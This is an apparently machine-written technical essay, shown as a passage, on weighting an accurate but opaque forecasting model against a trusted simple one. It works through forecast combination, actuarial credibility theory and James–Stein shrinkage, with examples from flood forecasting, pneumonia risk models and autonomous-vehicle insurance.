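# How much to rely on a capable opaque model against a trusted simple one

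## The problem of weighting two models

Many professional forecasters have two models for the same quantity. An insurer can estimate next year's claims with a short formula or with a machine-learning system. A hydrologist can predict a river's flow from equations for soil and snow, or from a neural network trained on past weather and flows. Often the newer model has the better record, but nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers. The older one is less accurate, but its users know how it works and roughly where it goes wrong. When the two disagree, the forecaster has to decide how much to rely on each. Statisticians have studied the general problem, called forecast combination, since the 1960s.

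Denmark's flood forecasters recently had to decide how much to rely on each kind of model. *Building a National Operational Flood Forecast System for Denmark* (Brendel, Martinsen and colleagues, 2026) compares the models built for the new service. DK-HYPE is a process-based model, whose equations represent water moving through soil, groundwater and rivers. DK-LSTM is a long short-term memory network, a kind of neural network that carries information forward through a time series. DK-LSTM took the least time to develop and matched observed river flows best. But it had difficulty with events outside its training conditions, such as storms with unusually heavy rain, and it gave no figures for soil moisture or local runoff, which can help the people deciding on a warning. The forecasters now base public warnings on DK-HYPE and use DK-LSTM as a supporting model.

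DK-HYPE is a *trusted simple model*, meaning that people can read its structure and know its likely failures. It may still be inaccurate, and it is simple only in a relative sense, since a national flood model is large. DK-LSTM is an *opaque model*, one that people judge mainly by its results because they do not understand its workings well enough to predict where it will fail. A *blend* is a weighted average of the two models' predictions. The *weight*, w, is the opaque model's share of the blend, from 0 to 1, and the simple model gets 1 − w.

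### Accuracy, evidence of accuracy, and understanding

Accuracy is how close a model's forecasts come to the outcomes. *The ability of LSTM to model snowmelt versus rainfall generated floods* (Bakke, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared a neural network with HBV, Norway's operational model, which tracks water through four stores (snow, soil and two runoff zones) and has 12 parameters that hydrologists tune for each catchment. The main score equals 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast no better than the river's average flow. The network averaged 0.85 and HBV 0.77, and the network scored higher in 98 of 103 catchments. Yet in five catchments HBV did better on at least two thirds of the study's measures. A model's accuracy depends on the cases it is tested on, and an average over catchments can hide the ones where the model with the lower average does better.

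A model's measured accuracy is also uncertain. Suppose one model's squared errors average 1 over 20 past cases and another's average 1 over 2,000. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, the standard error of that average is about 0.32 for the short record and 0.03 for the long one, so luck could have affected the short record's average much more. Even a long record may come from the wrong kind of test. The earth-science magazine Eos noted in *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* that most studies of machine learning for floods have compared it with historical simulations, not with the live systems that forecasters use during a flood, so they may overestimate how well it works. The Norwegian comparison has the same limit, because both models ran on observed weather and a working flood service has to use forecast weather.

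Being understandable is a separate property, and a hospital project from the mid-1990s shows how it can help. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. On one dataset, neural networks ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 percent of the time, against 77 percent for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of risk factors. But a rule-based system trained on the same kind of data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

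Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the mistake and correct it by changing the sign of one coefficient. They could have corrected how the networks handled asthma too, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns of this sort the networks had learned.

### Measuring the errors

An error is the outcome minus the forecast. *Bias* is the average error over many cases, and *variance* is the spread of the errors around that average. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, so a model with a bias of 1 and an error variance of 3 has a mean squared error of 4. Simple models tend to be biased because their few equations leave things out. Flexible models are usually less biased, but their predictions depend more on accidents of the training sample, which adds variance. A steady bias is easier to correct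 than variance, because a forecaster who has measured it can subtract it.

Two models have *correlated errors* when they tend to miss in the same direction on the same cases. For unbiased forecasts, the covariance, c, is the average product of the two errors, and the correlation is c divided by the product of their standard deviations. Ideally the errors would cancel, but Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, that this rarely happens, because forecasters usually build their models from overlapping information and with similar methods. Even models that work in entirely different ways, such as the Norwegian network and HBV, can share errors. Both underestimated most flood peaks (76 to 87 percent, depending on the model and the type of flood), and when both forecasts are too low, their average is too low as well.

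All of these quantities should come from *held-out data*, which is data not used to fit the models. A flexible model can match the quirks of the data it was fitted to, so its errors on that data make it look more accurate than it is, and a weight based on them would favor it too much. Bakke and colleagues fitted their network on the years 2004–2013 and used 2014–2018 to choose when to stop training. They then scored both models on 1994–2003 and 2019–2023, which they had not used to train either one. A forecaster who wants to blend the models needs to hold out one more set of data, because the cases used to set the weight cannot also give a fair test of the blend.

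Squared error measures the accuracy of a single-number forecast. For a probability forecast, a common measure is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 90 percent chance of flooding scores 0.11 if the flood comes and 2.30 if it does not. At 99 percent the scores are 0.01 and 4.61, so the extra confidence worsens the score after a wrong forecast far more than it improves the score after a right one.

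Statisticians like this score because it is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating exactly what he or she believes (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). To compare two models, one averages their scores over the same cases and prefers the model with the lower average. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect models differently, however much data there is. Whoever compares the models therefore has to choose a score that fits the decision.

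### Two kinds of shift

A *regime shift* is a change between the period used to set the weight and the period in which people use it. In an input shift, the inputs change but outcomes depend on them as before, as when heavier storms fall on a catchment that drains the way it always did. In a shift of the relationship, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, as they would if half the catchment were paved over. Using the pneumonia networks would quite possibly have caused a shift of this second kind. If hospitals had started sending asthmatics home because of the predictions, those patients would have lost the intensive care that made asthma look safe, and more of them would have died even though the patients themselves had not changed.

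The second kind is harder to notice, because a forecaster can see the inputs at once but has to wait for the outcomes, and it also seems to be common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that shifts in the relationship between inputs and outcomes were the most prevalent, although existing benchmarks implicitly focus on shifts in the inputs. Five datasets are too few to establish how often each kind occurs in general, but they suggest that checking the inputs alone is not enough.

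The distinction also cannot be applied directly to inputs outside the old data, as Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Suppose a training record stops at 80 millimetres of rain a day and a storm brings 150. To tell whether the relationship between rain and flow has changed at 150 millimetres, one would have to compare the new outcomes with the old relationship at that point, but the old data are compatible with any relationship there. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs with nearby old ones and compare outcomes across the pairs. This gives a usable measure of shift, but it cannot recover the old relationship at 150 millimetres. The Danish network's trouble with extreme storms is an example of this problem.

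### The best weight when nothing shifts

In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published an exact solution to the weighting problem for a stable world. In their paper, reprinted in Granger (2001) as *The Combination of Forecasts*, they object to the habit of finding the better forecast and discarding the other. They argue that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information, either because it uses variables that the better one ignores or because it assumes a different form of relationship between the variables. They were less sure of the second source, which does not always produce a combination that beats the better forecast.

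Let vS and vO be the error variances of the simple and the opaque model, and suppose both are unbiased. The blend's error is w times the opaque model's error plus (1 − w) times the simple model's. Squaring that and taking the average gives the blend's expected squared error:

V(w) = w²·vO + (1 − w)²·vS + 2w(1 − w)·c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

2w·vO − 2(1 − w)·vS + 2(1 − 2w)·c = 0

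and collecting the terms in w leaves

**w = (vS − c) / (vS + vO − 2c)**

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the gap is constant, so the solution is a minimum. The lecture note *Combination of Forecasts* gives the same derivation and adds that the best blend never has a larger error variance than the better of the two models. This must be true because using one model alone is a blend with w at 0 or 1.

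If a simple model has vS = 4, an opaque model has vO = 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, then the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and c = 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. The best weight on the opaque model is (4 − 0.5) / (4 + 1 − 1) = 0.875. The blend's expected squared error is then 0.94, compared with 1 for the opaque model alone, 4 for the simple model alone, and 1.5 for equal weights. This is a modest improvement of about 6 percent over the opaque model, but any weight between 0.75 and 1 gives some improvement.

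A model with four times the error variance can still deserve some weight. If all the weight is on the opaque model and 1 percent moves to the simple one, the simple model's variance is multiplied by 0.01 squared, so it adds only 0.0004. The opaque model's contribution falls by about 0.02 and the covariance term adds about 0.01, so the total variance drops from 1 to 0.9904. A small enough weight on the simple model reduces the total whenever c is smaller than vO, which in this example means a correlation below 0.5. For a given c, the simple model's variance determines how much weight it can receive before adding more stops helping.

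| Correlation of errors | Best w by the formula | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the models share most of their errors, so the formula gives the simple model a negative weight. This puts the combined forecast beyond the opaque model's, on the side away from the simple model's. If w is restricted to the range from 0 to 1, the best value is 1 and the error is 1.

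Bates and Granger's own example was airline traffic, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly forecast errors for passenger miles in 1953. Exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones, had a mean squared error of 196. The more elaborate Box–Jenkins method had 188, and the plain average of the two forecasts had 150. In July, for example, exponential smoothing missed by −24 and Box–Jenkins by +10, so their average missed by only −7. The product of the two methods' errors averaged 108 over the twelve months. With that value, the formula gives Box–Jenkins a weight of 0.53 and the combined forecast a mean squared error of 149.9, so the optimal weight barely improves on the plain average here.

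The formula assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. In the procedure that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) attributes to Bates and Granger, the forecaster corrects each set of forecasts for its average error, starts with equal weights, and then gives more weight to whichever forecast has had the lower squared error. *Combination of Forecasts* instead proposes regressing past outcomes on both forecasts and a constant, which absorbs any steady bias.

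### Other ways to use two models

A fixed average is only one way to combine two models:

- Average them, with a weight of w on the opaque model and 1 − w on the simple one.
- Correct a forecast by adding an estimate of its coming error; Liu and Vasnev add half of the previous month's error to the airline average and cut its mean squared error from 150 to 103.
- Route by case, with a *gate*, a rule that sets the weight for each input from some signal about that input.
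- Limit the opaque model by capping how far it can move the final forecast from the simple one.
- Fall back on a prediction or action chosen in advance when the opaque model no longer deserves reliance.

*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) separates the decision of when to trust a model from the decision of what to predict otherwise. People often make only one of these decisions. A *deviation signal*, which measures how far an input lies from the training data, can help with the first. It doesn't provide a forecast, so a *fallback* is still needed. A trusted simple model is an obvious candidate, though it too may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

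All these methods need some judgement about the size of the errors, and the formula makes that judgement look easier than it is because it treats vS, vO and c as known. Forecasters usually have to estimate these values from past errors, as Wang and colleagues note. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that when equal weights are best, estimating the weight only adds error.

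The formula also assumes the variances and the covariance are constant, and we cannot check that with more data from the same period. The Danish network's close fit to observed flows is evidence about vO in weather like that in its training record. A flood warning service also needs to know vO in storms heavier than any in that record.

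## Credibility theory: a weight that grows with the track record

Insurers had to decide how much to trust a short record long before anyone used neural networks. An insurer groups similar policyholders into a class and charges them all the same rate, based on the class's average claims. If one policyholder's claims stay below that average for several years, that policyholder can ask for a lower rate. The textbook chapter *Introduction To Limited Fluctuation Credibility* explains that no class is perfectly uniform, so a good record may reflect a lower risk. It may also be luck, so the actuary has to decide how far to lower the rate.

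Credibility theory answers with a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × collective mean

The *credibility factor*, Z, is the weight, from 0 to 1, given to the policyholder's own record. The collective mean is the average for the whole class.

### The limited-fluctuation rule

The first method for choosing Z came from workers' compensation insurance. The textbook section *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces it to a 1914 paper by Mowbray. The actuary chooses a tolerance, for example that the observed number of claims should fall within 5 percent of its expected value 90 percent of the time. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the expected count, N. To meet the tolerance, 1.645/√N must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least about 1,082. A record of that size gets "full credibility", or Z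 = 1. A smaller record gets Z = √(N/1,082), which keeps the random movement in the final rate within the same tolerance. With 271 claims, Z is 0.5.

This rule doesn't account for how much policyholders differ from one another. If everyone in a class had exactly the same risk, the class average would be the best estimate for each of them, and Z should be 0 however long the record. The rule would still give full weight to the record of anyone with 1,082 claims.

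### Bühlmann's result

American actuaries used another formula, Z = V/(V + k), where V is the volume of business and k is a constant. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Hans Bühlmann wrote that it had worked excellently on a wide range of problems, although actuaries were still looking for a general proof. His own proof requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of claims or about how risks are distributed across policyholders.

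Each policyholder has a long-run average claim, m, which nobody observes directly. Across the class, m has mean μ and variance τ² (the between-group variance), which measures how much policyholders differ. Each policyholder's yearly claims also vary around m, and the average of this variance across the class is σ² (the within-group variance). The actuary has n years of claims with average x̄ and estimates m by a + b·x̄, choosing a and b to minimize the expected squared error.

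The error splits into two parts:

a + b·x̄ − m = b(x̄ − m) + [a − (1 − b)m]

The first part is the luck in the record. It averages zero whatever m is, so it is uncorrelated with the second part and the two mean squares simply add. If the years are independent, the mean square of the first part is b²σ²/n. The second part has the smallest mean square when a = (1 − b)μ, which leaves (1 − b)²τ². The total is

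expected squared error = b²σ²/n + (1 − b)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives bσ²/n = (1 − b)τ². Solving for b, which is the credibility factor, gives

**Z = n / (n + K), where K = σ² / τ²**

This is Bates and Granger's formula for two forecasts with uncorrelated errors. Here the two forecasts are the record, with error variance σ²/n, and the collective mean, with error variance τ².

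K is the number of observations at which the record and the collective mean get equal weight. With K = 100, Z is 0.2 after 25 observations, 0.5 after 100, 0.9 after 900 and 0.99 after 9,900.

Suppose drivers in a class average 0.10 claims a year, and their true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.032, so τ² is 0.001. For rare, independent claims, the variance of a yearly count is about equal to its mean, so σ² is about 0.10 and K is 100. A driver with no claims in 25 years then gets a weight of 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2 on their own record, and an estimated rate of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. This is only 20 percent below the class average, because even a driver of average risk would be expected to make just two or three claims in that time.

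Bühlmann's formula gives the best *linear* estimate, and a full Bayesian calculation can sometimes do better. In some common cases the two agree exactly, as the open textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains. One such case is estimating a success rate with a beta prior. If the prior is equivalent to α successes and β failures, and a new record has x successes in n trials, the Bayesian estimate is (α + x)/(α + β + n). This is the credibility formula with K = α + β, so K is the number of imaginary trials the prior represents.

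### Unequal exposure, and where K comes from

A fleet of 300 vans produces much more evidence in a year than a single van. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the model to records of different sizes. An observation with exposure e, measured in vehicle-years or miles, has variance σ²/e. The actuary weights each observation by its exposure, and the credibility factor becomes Z = E/(E + K), where E is the group's total exposure and K is now in the same units.

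Bühlmann left open how to estimate σ² and τ² from data. Actuaries now usually do it by comparing several groups. They estimate σ² as the average variance within the groups. For τ², they take the variance of the groups' averages and subtract σ²/n, because the luck in each average inflates that variance.

Suppose four groups have ten years of data each, the average variance inside a group is 50, and the variance of the four averages is 7. Luck accounts for 50/10 = 5 of that 7. This leaves τ² = 2, so K = 25 and Z = 10/35, or 0.29. If the variance of the four averages had been 5 or less, the estimate of τ² would be zero and the groups' own records would get no weight.

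The weak point is the figure of 7, which rests on only four numbers. If the variation is bell-shaped, its standard error is about 5.7, so a much larger or smaller K would fit the data almost as well as 25. More years per group would reduce the luck in each average, but estimating how much groups differ requires more groups. James–Stein estimation, a related method, also sets the amount of shrinkage from the spread among groups. Actuaries sometimes choose K by judgment, according to *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*. A larger K makes rates more stable but slower to respond to experience.

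### Applying the formula to two models

A forecaster with a simple model and an opaque one can use the same mathematics, but must choose carefully what to treat as the policyholder. A natural choice is a domain, such as a river catchment, a line of insurance or a hospital. For each past case, the forecaster subtracts the opaque model's squared error from the simple model's, so the difference is positive when the opaque model did better. The unknown quantity is the long-run average of this difference in a domain, which is the opaque model's true advantage there. The observed average is the domain's own experience, and the average advantage over all domains is the collective mean.

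Suppose the opaque model's advantage averages 1.0 over all domains and K is 100. In a new domain it does worse than the simple model, with an average advantage of −1.0. After 25 cases the estimate is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.6, so the forecaster should still expect the opaque model to do better. After 100 cases the estimate is 0, and after 900 it is −0.8.

Z weighs the evidence about reliability. It is a different quantity from w, the opaque model's share of the blend, but a little algebra connects them. For unbiased models, the advantage equals vS − vO, the difference between the two error variances. Let G be the average squared gap between the two forecasts, which is the denominator of the Bates–Granger formula. That formula can then be written as

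**w = 1/2 + advantage / (2G)**

The forecaster can measure G without waiting for any outcomes, because it depends only on the forecasts. The advantage does need outcomes, and this is the number to shrink. With G = 4, the new domain gives these weights:

| Cases in the new domain | Z | Estimated advantage | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.575 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
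| 900 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.400 |

Here Z rises while w falls, because the forecaster becomes more certain that the opaque model is worse in this domain. Using Z as the blend weight would give the opaque model 90 percent of the weight in the forecast after 900 disappointing cases.

The result depends on the new domain being a reasonable draw from the same population as the old ones, as a catchment chosen at random probably is. The average over other catchments is less informative about a catchment that worries the forecaster because it has a new dam, since that catchment is not such a draw.

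The number of cases can also overstate the evidence. Nine hundred daily river forecasts may cover only a few dozen separate weather events, and errors within one event tend to be alike. Bühlmann noted that the proof still holds without independence if the actuary replaces σ²/n with the true variance of the average. For daily forecasts that variance can be many times larger than σ²/n, so Z should be lower than it would be if the days were independent.

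The linear formula works less well when disasters are rare. Suppose an opaque model works well in 95 percent of domains and fails completely in the other 5 percent. Three enormous errors in a row in a new domain would be strong evidence that it is one of the bad ones, and a Bayesian forecaster who knew about the two types would react at once. With K = 100, the linear formula gives those three cases a combined weight of about 0.03. The size of the errors would still move the estimate, but the formula gives them no extra weight for matching the pattern of a bad domain.

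An actuarial remedy for very large claims would make this worse. Bühlmann describes work by Marcel Derron showing that leaving out the largest claim can raise the credibility of the rest. This makes sense for an insurer who prices large claims separately. A forecaster who dropped the opaque model's largest errors would get a steadier estimate of its advantage in ordinary cases but lose the evidence about the failures that matter most.

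### Credibility formulas against machine learning

Credibility models are themselves trusted simple models, and actuaries have tested them against machine learning on agricultural insurance data from a European pool. The data covered 11 years for the whole market and five for one company. The task was to predict that company's losses in the final year, counted in damaged units.

The main credibility models arranged risks in a hierarchy, with the whole portfolio at the top, then risk classes, then smaller groups. Each group's estimate is a credibility-weighted average of its own experience and the estimate for the level above, so an actuary can follow a prediction down the hierarchy and see how much each level contributed. These models were compared with a neural network and boosted trees, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

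The actuaries fitted every model three ways: on the company's data alone, on the market's data (which included the company's), and on the market's data with an adjustment to the company. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) on the company's final year.

| Model | Company data | Market data | Market data, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 4,912 | 3,066 | 3,199 |
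| Neural network | 4,977 | 3,195 | 3,368 |
| Hierarchical credibility, categories only | 5,724 | 3,154 | 5,126 |
| Hierarchical credibility, with numerical variables | 4,192 | 4,583 | 4,578 |
| Credibility by territory only | 4,560 | 4,566 | 4,584 |

With only the company's data, two of the credibility models, one of which used only territory, had smaller errors than either machine-learning model. With the market's data, boosted trees had the smallest error, but the best credibility model's error was only 3 percent larger. Moving from company to market data cut the boosted trees' error by 38 percent, so the amount of data mattered much more than the choice between those two models.

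The boosted trees had a clearer lead in ranking policies from low to high risk. On the company's data alone, they scored 0.924 on an index where 1 is best, compared with 0.891 for the best credibility model. An insurer deciding which customers to accept may care more about ranking than about squared error. A single test year is also weak evidence, since agricultural losses vary greatly from year to year. On the company's data alone, the boosted trees predicted about 19 percent more losses than occurred.

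### Building the formula into a network

*The Credibility Transformer* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2024) puts a version of the credibility formula inside a neural network. A transformer is a network that uses a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each piece of the input contributes to a result. Here the input is nine facts about a car insurance policy, such as the driver's age and the make of the car. The network also has an extra slot for a summary, which starts with no information about the policy.

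During training, the network usually predicts claims from the summary of the nine facts. In a random 10 percent of training steps, it predicts from an empty summary instead. The best prediction without any facts is the portfolio average, so the empty summary learns to represent that average. When Richman and colleagues made a trained network predict from the empty summary alone, it gave every policy the same claim rate of 7.35 percent a year, the average in the training data.

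The 90 percent share applies only in training, and the network always uses the informed summary for actual forecasts. But attention creates a second weighted average inside that summary, with a share P for the portfolio information and 1 − P for the facts about the policy. In the network that Richman and colleagues examined, P averaged about 6.5 percent and never went much above 12.5 percent. The network learns to set P from the policy's features, whereas Bühlmann's Z depends on the number of past observations.

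The mechanism improved accuracy only slightly. On 67,801 French car policies kept out of training, a larger version of the network had an error score of 23.577 when 2 percent of the training steps used the empty summary, and 23.607 when none did. Predicting the average for everyone scored 25.445. The mechanism therefore accounted for less than 2 percent of the network's improvement over that average. It also made results vary a little less between training runs.

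In a later version that uses actual claims experience, *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025) gave the network up to 1,000 similar past policies, with their outcomes, alongside the policies it had to price. Each outcome has a weight of v/(v + κ), where v is the length of time the policy was insured and κ corresponds to K. Attention then determines how much each similar policy contributes. Averaged over several training runs, the error score fell from 23.711 for the original small network to 23.676. The new network had about 27 times as many parameters, so some of the gain may come from its size.

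These networks use credibility to make better predictions, but they remain opaque. A low P means that the network relies mostly on the policy's features and little on the portfolio average. It doesn't show that the network uses those features correctly, so an insurer still needs an outside track record to decide how much weight to give the network.

### Insuring a driver that changes

Driverless cars put the theory under strain, because the insured driver is software and its maker keeps replacing it. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. All involved Waymo cars driving themselves in four metropolitan areas. Jang estimated from the company's published totals that the cars had covered about 116 million miles there in that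 period. The Bühlmann–Straub formula gave these results, with rates in crashes per million miles:

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Z | Credibility estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin's crash rate is nearly twice the overall rate of 5.59, but its estimate is close to those for San Francisco and Los Angeles because its record is short.

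If crashes were random events at a fixed rate in each city, the same totals would give a K below 1 million miles, and every city would have a Z above 0.9. Jang's K is much larger because the within-city variance comes from comparing software versions and quarters, and crash rates differed between them far more than chance would explain. Some of that variation may be error in estimating the miles, and some is probably real change in the risk, which the classical formula treats as noise. Austin's low weight may therefore reflect unstable crash rates as much as a shortage of miles.

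These crash rates also differ from insurance rates because the regulator's data include crashes that were another driver's fault. Jang notes that liability claims against Waymo have been roughly ten times rarer.

Bühlmann's article distinguishes uniformity across the policyholders in a class from the uniformity of each policyholder over time. Credibility theory drops the first assumption but, in its basic form, keeps the second. The second is roughly true of human drivers, because the driving population changes slowly. But a software release can change every car in a fleet at once, and the miles driven before such a change are evidence about a version no longer in use. Jang argues that the Waymo driver of mid-2024 was a different risk from that of mid-2023.

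Jang addresses this by giving each software version its own effect on the crash rate, alongside effects for the city and for combinations of the two. The model can then use what two versions have in common without treating them as identical. The public data hardly allow a test of this, because they list only three versions and one of them accounts for about 99 percent of the crashes.

Cities also differ in ways that matter, but the classical formula pulls each city's estimate toward the same overall mean. Jang instead makes each estimate draw more on data from similar cities. A small neural network is trained on roads, population, land use and past crashes in 5,239 small areas across seven cities, and learns to place areas with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging over a city's areas gives each pair of cities a similarity score of up to 1. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco,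 and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin. If Waymo started service in Boston, the model would base its first estimate of the city's effect largely on San Francisco, then rely more on Boston's own crashes as miles accumulated there.

To test this, Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Treating all cities as one pool gave a total log-likelihood of −133, where values closer to zero are better. Allowing cities to differ improved this to −28. Adding the learned similarities gave −30, which is no improvement. In simulations where the similarities did drive crash rates, it took about twelve cities before a single test would usually favor them over a cruder measure of similarity. Four cities are too few to settle whether the idea works, and the simulations can't settle it because the similarities drive crash rates in them by design.

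Jang's crash-rate estimates for new cities depend heavily on the software version. The model gives Boston a median of 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 8.28, and Denver a median of 0.98. Both medians are far below the rate in any of the four existing cities. The dominant software version multiplies the fitted crash rate by about six, and the new-city figures appear to leave that effect out. If so, they describe a car with typical software from some wider population of versions, not the software that cars in Boston would run.

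### When the risk keeps drifting

The branch of credibility theory that deals with changing risks is called evolutionary credibility. Bühlmann credited Bichsel (1967), in *Experience rating in subsets of risks*, with extending experience rating to risks that change randomly over time. In the simplest version, the true risk follows a random walk, moving by a small random amount between observations. Let q be the variance of each move and r the variance of the noise in each observation.

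Suppose the current estimate has error variance P. By the next observation the risk has moved, so the variance has grown to P + q. The new observation has error variance r. Weighing the two by the same rule as before gives the new observation a share of

Z = (P + q) / (P + q + r)

The updated estimate then has error variance Z·r. After many observations this stops changing, so P = Z·r. Substituting that into the formula gives

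Z² + (q/r)Z − q/r = 0

If the drift variance is 1 percent of the noise variance, then q/r = 0.01 and Z is about 0.095.

This Z is the weight given to the newest observation, and the previous estimate gets the rest. If the risk never changed, Z would shrink toward zero as the record grew, because each new case would add less to the history. With drift, Z settles at a constant between 0 and 1. Older observations lose about 9.5 percent of their weight at each step, and the latest ten carry 63 percent of the total. Even if the record contains 900 observations, the estimate is never more precise than an average of ten or eleven observations of a stable risk.

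That is a large loss from a small drift. The standard deviation of each move is only a tenth of that of the noise, too small to notice from one case to the next. The length of the memory is roughly √(r/q), so 100 observations are useful only if the drift variance is below about one ten-thousandth of the noise variance. A forecaster who relies on several hundred past cases to establish an opaque model's advantage assumes that the advantage has been almost perfectly stable.

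Some kinds of change are also harder to track than a random walk. Bühlmann suggested that actuaries study trends as well, and under a steady trend the estimate above would always lag about ten steps behind. After a sudden jump, such as one caused by a new software release, the estimate would take seven observations to close half the gap. An insurer who knows the release date can do better by increasing the assumed uncertainty on that day, which raises Z for the next few observations. The user of an opaque model can't make this adjustment if the supplier updates the model without notice.

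## Shrinkage estimators and inference with machine predictions

Credibility theory pulls a policyholder's record toward the class average because members of a class resemble one another. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that pulling estimates toward a common point can lower their total error even when the quantities are unrelated. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. It moves a noisy estimate toward a steadier target, accepting some bias in return for less variance. Later work replaced the fixed target with a second source of estimates, such as a machine-learning model, so the same mathematics can set the weight between a model and direct measurements.

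### James–Stein shrinkage

Suppose a forecaster measures p separate quantities once each. Every measurement is unbiased, and its error follows a bell curve with known variance σ². If the forecaster takes each measurement at face value, the total expected squared error is pσ². The estimator that Stein published with Willard James in 1961 multiplies all the measurements by one factor instead:

**estimate = (1 − (p − 2)σ²/S) × measurement**

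Here S is the sum of the squared measurements. The formula shrinks the measurements toward zero, but a forecaster can use any target fixed in advance by subtracting it from the measurements, applying the formula, and adding it back.

Shrinking helps because noise spreads measurements out. On average, S exceeds the sum of the squared true values by pσ², so the measurements as a group lie too far from the target, although nobody can tell which ones do. Li and Ignatiadis (2025) explain the link to Bayesian estimates like those of credibility theory in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*. If the true values vary around the target with variance τ², the best factor is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is the credibility factor for a single observation. Estimating the denominator by S/(p − 2) gives the James–Stein formula.

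That argument assumes something about how the true values vary, but the result holds for any true values at all. The lecture text *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives it from an identity of Stein's. Write x for the list of measurements, θ for the true values and g = (p − 2)σ²x/S for the amount by which shrinking moves the estimates. The move changes the total squared error by

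|g|² − 2g·(x − θ)

The first term equals (p − 2)²σ⁴/S. For errors that follow a bell curve, Stein's identity says that the expected value of g·(x − θ) is σ² times the expected sum of the derivatives of each part of g with respect to its own measurement. That works out at (p − 2)²σ⁴/S again, so the second term is twice as large as the first and has the opposite sign. The total becomes

**expected squared error = pσ² − (p − 2)²σ⁴ × E[1/S]**

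where E[1/S] is the expected value of 1/S. With three or more quantities this is always below pσ².

If ten quantities are each measured with unit variance, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 10. Shrinkage cuts this to 2 if all ten true values equal the target, and to about 9.4 if their squared distances from the target add up to 100. A badly chosen target loses most of the gain, but the expected total is never higher than that of the raw measurements.

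But the guarantee covers only the total error. Suppose nine of the ten true values equal the target and the tenth lies four standard deviations away. Shrinkage lowers the expected total error from 10 to about 7.2, but it raises the tenth quantity's expected error from 1 to about 2.9, because the other nine cause the estimator to move its estimate too far toward the target. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, note that shrinkage has no guaranteed advantage for any particular quantity. A national flood service that cares about average accuracy over many rivers might accept a larger error on one of them, though the people living beside that river might not.

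The formula also has a flaw when the measurements lie very close to the target. If S is less than (p − 2)σ², the factor is negative and every estimate changes sign. *Some notes on improving upon the James-Stein estimator* describes the standard fix, which sets a negative factor to zero. This version always has a lower expected total error than the original.

### Shrinking toward a second source

In 1991 Green and Strawderman adapted the idea to two sources, one unbiased and the other possibly biased. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, give the resulting rule. Let D be the sum, over all p quantities, of the squared gap between the two sources, and let σ² be the variance of the unbiased source. Then

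**weight on the unbiased source = 1 − (p − 2)σ²/D**

with a minimum of zero, and the biased source gets the rest. For ten quantities with unit variance, a squared gap of 20 gives the unbiased source a weight of 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. A squared gap of 80 gives it 0.9. If the gap is 8 or less, all the weight goes to the possibly biased source.

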